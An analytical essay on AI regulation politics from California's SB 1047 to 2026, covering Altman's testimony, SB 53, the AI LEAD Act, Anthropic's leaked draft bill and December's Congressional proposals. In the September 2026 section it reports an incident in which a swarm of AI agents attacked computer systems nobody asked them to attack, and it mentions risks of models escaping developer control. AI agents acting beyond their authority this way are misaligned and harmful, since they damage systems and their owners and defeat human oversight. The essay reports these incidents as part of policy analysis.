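Mozilla, a more disinterested critic, reached a similar conclusion in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), warning that the bill would hurt open-source developers and give a few large companies even more control over AI. Mozilla may have been right about the effect, since startups build on free models and would suffer if Meta stopped releasing them. But the theory that big companies wanted the bill is wrong. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, with only Anthropic and Elon Musk in cautious support.

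Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) began its case by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. His main objection, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported, was that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security." He was objecting to the same threshold that had answered the complaint about startups.

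### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted light regulation. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) records the exchange that drew most attention. Cruz first attacked SB 1047, which he said had been "overwhelmingly defeated," although the legislature had passed it and only the governor's veto had stopped it. He then asked how much it would harm America's chances of winning the AI race if it followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI."

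"I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

The licence and pre-release tests Altman had proposed two years earlier were a form of prior approval. Cruz's question was loaded, since few witnesses would defend anything "heavy-handed." It also covered AI in general, while Altman had wanted to license only models above a threshold. Altman could have drawn that distinction, but he talked instead about chips, data and the danger of setting standards too early.

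Altman did support some regulation. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. "No, I think some policy is good," Altman said, adding that he had grown more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works." He told Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota that regulating according to risk made sense to him. But when Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards, the other three witnesses said yes, while Altman said it could help but was not needed.

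In 2023 Altman had described his proposed licence as meant for hypothetical future systems. By 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and a wait for approval might have delayed OpenAI's next release. His complaint about Europe suggests that such delays had become a practical concern. He said new products often reached Europeans late because of the long process before a model could be released, and that being months behind was painful for users.

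### Was he sincere in 2023?

Gary Marcus, who had vouched for Altman's sincerity while sitting beside him at the hearing, took it back on the hearing's second anniversary. "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have," he wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025). He cited the European lobbying and the new testimony, and concluded that Altman was very good at judging an audience and telling people what they wanted to hear.

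Marcus also corrected Altman's statement to senators that he held no equity in OpenAI. According to Marcus, Altman had an indirect stake through his holdings in Y Combinator, a startup investor. Altman also owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he later gave up under pressure. Marcus did not say how much the stake was worth, so this hardly shows that Altman was testifying to enrich himself, but his statement about equity is much weaker evidence of disinterest than it seemed in 2023.

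Marcus's theory accounts for both of Altman's performances, since the senators in 2023 regretted not acting on social media and Cruz objected to regulation. One less damning explanation is that Donald Trump had returned to the White House and was undoing Joe Biden's AI policies, so a federal licence had little chance. That explains why Altman might stop asking for one, but not why he would call the idea disastrous.

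Competition with China is a better reason for an honest change of mind. Altman told the committee that American models were the best in the world, but ahead by "not a huge amount of time." Senators asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose open models had impressed them. In 2023 Altman had also mentioned the danger of losing ground to China and still recommended a licence, but a reasonable person could give that danger more weight once the gap had narrowed.

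OpenAI may have written its letter on SB 1047 because it prefers federal rules to state ones, since a company may well want one national licence rather than fifty state ones. But that preference cannot explain the answer to Cruz, because he asked what would happen if there were a national approval requirement.

This is evidence against the simple claim that OpenAI planned to win protection through licensing. A company with that plan would have tried to have the European label applied to its smaller rivals, asked California for a stricter bill, and told Cruz that a licence for the most powerful models was worth the delay. OpenAI did the opposite in each case. It may still have had a subtler plan. For example, it may have wanted only a federal licence that it had helped to write, or it may have wanted a barrier in 2023 and dropped the idea when approval began to look burdensome.

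But opposing strict rules is not evidence of sincerity either, because companies that care only about profit usually oppose rules that cost them money, whether or not they have publicly asked for regulation.

### State laws and campaign money

At the May hearing Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned against approval requirements "including at state levels," and Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave complained of "a patchwork of regulatory overlays." Later that month the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

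Preemption can help newcomers, because a startup selling in every state has to learn the same fifty sets of rules as OpenAI with fewer lawyers. But the ten-year ban would have replaced state laws with no federal safety standard at all. Developers would have given up nothing, and people harmed by AI would have lost whatever protection their states gave them. In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to override state laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times in June. On this issue, OpenAI's conduct fits the description of a company that wants goodwill without binding rules, while Anthropic wanted states to keep the power to regulate it.

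Wiener tried again in California with SB 53, which required the biggest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protected whistleblowers. Anthropic was the first large AI company to support the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, while large business and technology groups opposed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had made similar commitments to federal or European authorities.

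SB 53 left out much of what companies had disliked in SB 1047. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a developer would have to disclose whether it could shut a model down but would not need that ability. To spare startups, the committee added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to the existing computing threshold, and the final law raised the figure to $500 million. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic's support again counts in its favour, though less than in 2024, because the law mostly requires the company to publish and follow policies it already had.

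The companies and their leaders also began to spend on elections. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees supporting candidates who favoured light national rules over state ones. It had more than $100 million in initial commitments. Meta started its own committees that summer and autumn, with tens of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

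In 2023, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for oversight of superintelligence, and Andreessen accused AI executives of seeking a government-blessed cartel. Two years later, both were funding the same campaign against strict regulation. Brockman used his own money, not OpenAI's, but his funding is hard to reconcile with a plan to use regulation as protection against competition from startups.

### Durbin turns to liability

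On 29 September 2025, Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies, as Hawley had suggested at the 2023 hearing. Durbin, who had described the companies' request for regulation as historic, did not end up sponsoring a licensing requirement. "Big Tech's time to police itself is over," he said in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. He had previewed the bill at a hearing where three parents testified that chatbots had harmed their children.

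The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products, like cars or toys. A developer would be liable for harm if it failed to take reasonable care in designing the system, gave inadequate warnings or broke an explicit promise about it. It would also be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, so a victim could win even if the developer had taken every possible care. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could all sue, and companies could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* noted that state laws would stay in force except where they conflicted with the Act.

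This design avoids several of the dangers that critics saw in licensing. Newcomers would not have to wait for an agency's permission to compete. Developers also could not rely on a friendly regulator to protect them from lawsuits, because under the bill, complying with a safety regulation does not by itself defeat a claim. But lawsuits would come too late to prevent the catastrophes that Altman and Amodei had warned about.

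Liability could still favour incumbents. The bill has no threshold, so a startup with three employees faces the same kind of lawsuit as Google. If the developer is insolvent, a court may make the business that deployed the system pay instead. Business customers would have a good reason to buy from a developer that can afford to lose in court.

The endorsers on the committee's list were mostly child-safety groups, trial lawyers and technology campaigners. The only AI company was Bria AI, whose strategy chief hoped for clear standards and not only punishment after the fact. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the bill would set American AI back.

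The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and in late August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it only as introduced. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Durbin, who did not run for re-election, leaves the Senate the same day.

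## The renewed requests of 2026

On 30 November 2026, four years to the day after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on how fast their industry develops AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that the companies were "begging" for such limits, a stronger word than Durbin's "plead." Anthropic's requests were far more specific than Altman's in 2023.

### From testing to a speed limit

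OpenAI had published a proposal for federal law at the start of June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the proposal for specifying preemption much more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models.

Anthropic's proposal followed eight days later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why the company now wanted more than the transparency laws it had supported. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them. Since then, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Amodei wanted the government to treat the most powerful models like aircraft. Outside testers would examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons,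 loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Trump had already signed an executive order on AI, but Amodei wanted mandatory tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes the company's proposal, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its proposal.

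In September Amodei went further and asked for AI development itself to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is what Amodei called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

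He proposed that every leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek cooperation with China. Altman agreed within hours.

On 29 September the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which called for steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses the deadline will not have broken the law.

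In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." His outline has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and government power to block the training or release of dangerous models. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

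Altman and Brockman published their own OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. This resembles the checkpoint in the licence Altman proposed in 2023, though he had told Cruz in 2025 that heavy-handed prior approval would be disastrous. But the limits would rise over time. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, called the memo a fancy way of saying "there are no limits."

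OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. The two companies agreed that there should be a limit but disagreed on how to tell when a model had reached it.

### The bill Anthropic circulated privately

Anthropic had meanwhile written a bill, and Politico obtained the confidential draft in October. A company spokesperson told the publication that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

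The power to block a model was much narrower than the June summary suggested. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

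In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found further weaknesses in the bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53.

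| | Altman's 2023 licence | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | Amodei's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A level of capability, left undefined | 10^25 FLOP, plus a revenue or spending test | 10^25 FLOP | A wait before a new model helps build the next |
| **Power to block** | An agency refuses or withdraws the licence | Government blocks or deters release | Commerce must win a court order | Government blocks training or release |
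| **Audits** | Independent experts | At least one qualified independent evaluator | Self-certified evaluators, whom the lab may pay | Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators |
| **Cost to the proposer** | Little at first, because it was meant for future systems | Tests, security and fines tied to revenue | Audits, possibly cheap ones | Slower development |

The leaked draft does not fit well with the theory that Anthropic wants expensive rules to keep out competitors. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, and a startup could afford a cheap audit. The draft is better evidence for another kind of capture, in which companies choose and pay their own inspectors and the regulator has little power to overrule them.

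Anthropic had a reason to fear a stronger regulator. Hashim thought the bill came from a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, noted that the government had already used such a power on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in a "terrible ad hoc fashion." A company in that position might reasonably want a judge involved. But Mowshowitz argued that when a mistake could be irreversible, the government should be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

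Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the damage thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of so large a power. He conceded that the preemption wording needed revision. Amodei conceded more in a post on 7 December, which a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), reproduces in translation. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a seemingly complete bill and that its preemption clause was too broad, but denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. These concessions matter, but they came after the leak, and what a company gives lawmakers in private is usually better evidence of what it will accept than an essay by its chief executive.

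### Sacks and the 10^25 threshold

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In a post about the leaked bill, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that some of its ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but said that, as written, it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley."

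Sacks returned to the threshold on 30 November, after Amodei's new essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he compared the threshold of 10^25 operations with the roughly 10^27 needed to train leading models. A model could therefore reach the threshold with one hundredth of a leading model's computing. Sacks said that big labs could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the makers of many small custom models could not.

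He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. For a rough estimate of the cost, suppose a developer rents Nvidia's H100 chips at $2 an hour and each performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^25 operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, while 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but a well-funded startup could still cross the threshold now. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the 10^25 run will cost about $3.5 million in five years, and quite small companies will be able to cross the threshold too.

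But the June framework would not cover a startup that spends $14 million on a model and earns $20 million a year, far below both the $500 million revenue threshold and the $1 billion research threshold. The rules would apply to it only if it grew enormously or raised enough money to spend like a major lab. Since the leaked bill was supposed to turn the framework into law, it ought to contain the same test. If it does, Sacks's "eventually" is true only of startups that become large companies, unless inflation and the industry's growth push many more firms past the fixed dollar thresholds.

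His complaint still holds in a weaker form, because the law would cover medium-sized firms whose models are well behind the frontier. Spending $10 million on compliance would take 2% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% from one with $50 billion. A business may also adapt an open-weight model whose original training exceeded 10^25 operations. If the law counts those operations, even an adaptation that used little computing is above the computing threshold, and the business is exempt only if its revenue is low enough.

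Anthropic has a safety reason for wanting a low threshold. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it warned that the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP might miss some powerful models, and better algorithms have since made that more likely. Lowering the threshold tenfold covers more of the dangerous models, but also more of Anthropic's competitors. The revenue test still exempts small competitors, which counts against the claim that Anthropic aims to burden startups.

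### Slowing down without permission

Sacks also argued that the companies did not need a law. He wrote in September that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks also told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel." He thought product liability and market pressure already disciplined them, and he questioned the independence of METR, which Amodei had named as a possible embedded evaluator.

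A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and one of them may release the dangerous model at about the same time anyway. Each company might therefore be honest about its fears and accept a delay that applied to everyone, but still refuse to go first.

An agreement among the companies would solve that, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A promise by several labs to delay products could look like a promise to restrict supply, and a good purpose might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Amodei wrote only that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Other forms, such as sharing safety research, carry much less legal risk than agreeing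 on release dates.

Sacks's point has some force against Anthropic, because the company has slowed down a little on its own. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anthropic also pushed back its release schedule and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

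The law Amodei wants would impose a wait four to six times as long. The gap is consistent with his argument that a company can accept more restraint when its rivals are equally restrained, and it is roughly the amount of extra restraint that Anthropic is unwilling to accept alone.

Apart from any effect on compliance costs, a common speed limit could help the leading company keep its lead, because labs that must all wait the same number of days tend to stay in the same order. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." If the speed limit used the June framework's revenue test, small companies could keep moving and perhaps catch up, but Anthropic's large rivals could not.

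On liability, Sacks was close to Durbin, who had proposed letting victims sue AI companies. Amodei disagreed that lawsuits were enough, but he did not ask for protection from them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company in court. He also wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed in most areas. These positions are the opposite of what a company would request if it wanted regulation to give it immunity.

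### Anthropic's interests and the case for believing it

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower progress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the AI race, had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. He granted that Amodei's fears were genuine but objected that the industry should not police itself, whatever its leaders feel.

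In a shorter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO," the planned share sale. He also attacked the comparison between METR's evaluators and the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, arguing that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, while METR cannot punish Anthropic. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, since it would legally require embedded evaluators and give the government power to block a model.

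Karpf worried that Anthropic would escape real government control, while Sacks worried that it would get the government to control everyone else. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative National Review, was closer to Sacks. She described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on all frontier companies, and said the proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. Her account of the reception partly conflicts with the support that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had voiced for Amodei's general direction in September.

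There are good reasons to believe the fear is real. VandeHei and Allen reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Many of them would probably lose money if training stopped, and they were not addressing senators. Amodei confirmed some of that reporting, and disclosed the training delay just as investors were valuing Anthropic.

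The sacrifices so far look small, however. The investment firm Wedbush expected Amodei's letter to have no material near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs, according to EconoTimes. A six-week delay is a sacrifice when competitors are moving quickly, but it may also prevent a security failure that would ruin the share sale.

### The bills in December

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

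The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, comes closest to the licence Altman requested in 2023, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is closer to Amodei's outline. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim considered the original version, which she introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, much stronger than Anthropic's draft.

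In his 7 December post, Amodei promised to be closely involved in the coming legislation, both in the states and in Congress. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic would support bills that fit his five elements or seek changes to those bills, and he said people would soon see that the company was serious. In his November essay, according to Mowshowitz's list, he asked by name for the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. These aim to restrict China's access to advanced chips and would restrain chip sellers more than Anthropic.

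The other companies had committed to less. Altman and Brockman offered principles for shared limits. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation." None of these statements supports any of the three bills. The SAFE AI Act contains enough of what Amodei requested that Anthropic would have to explain opposing it, and Altman would have to choose between the positions he gave the Senate in 2023 and 2025 when responding to the MONITOR Act.
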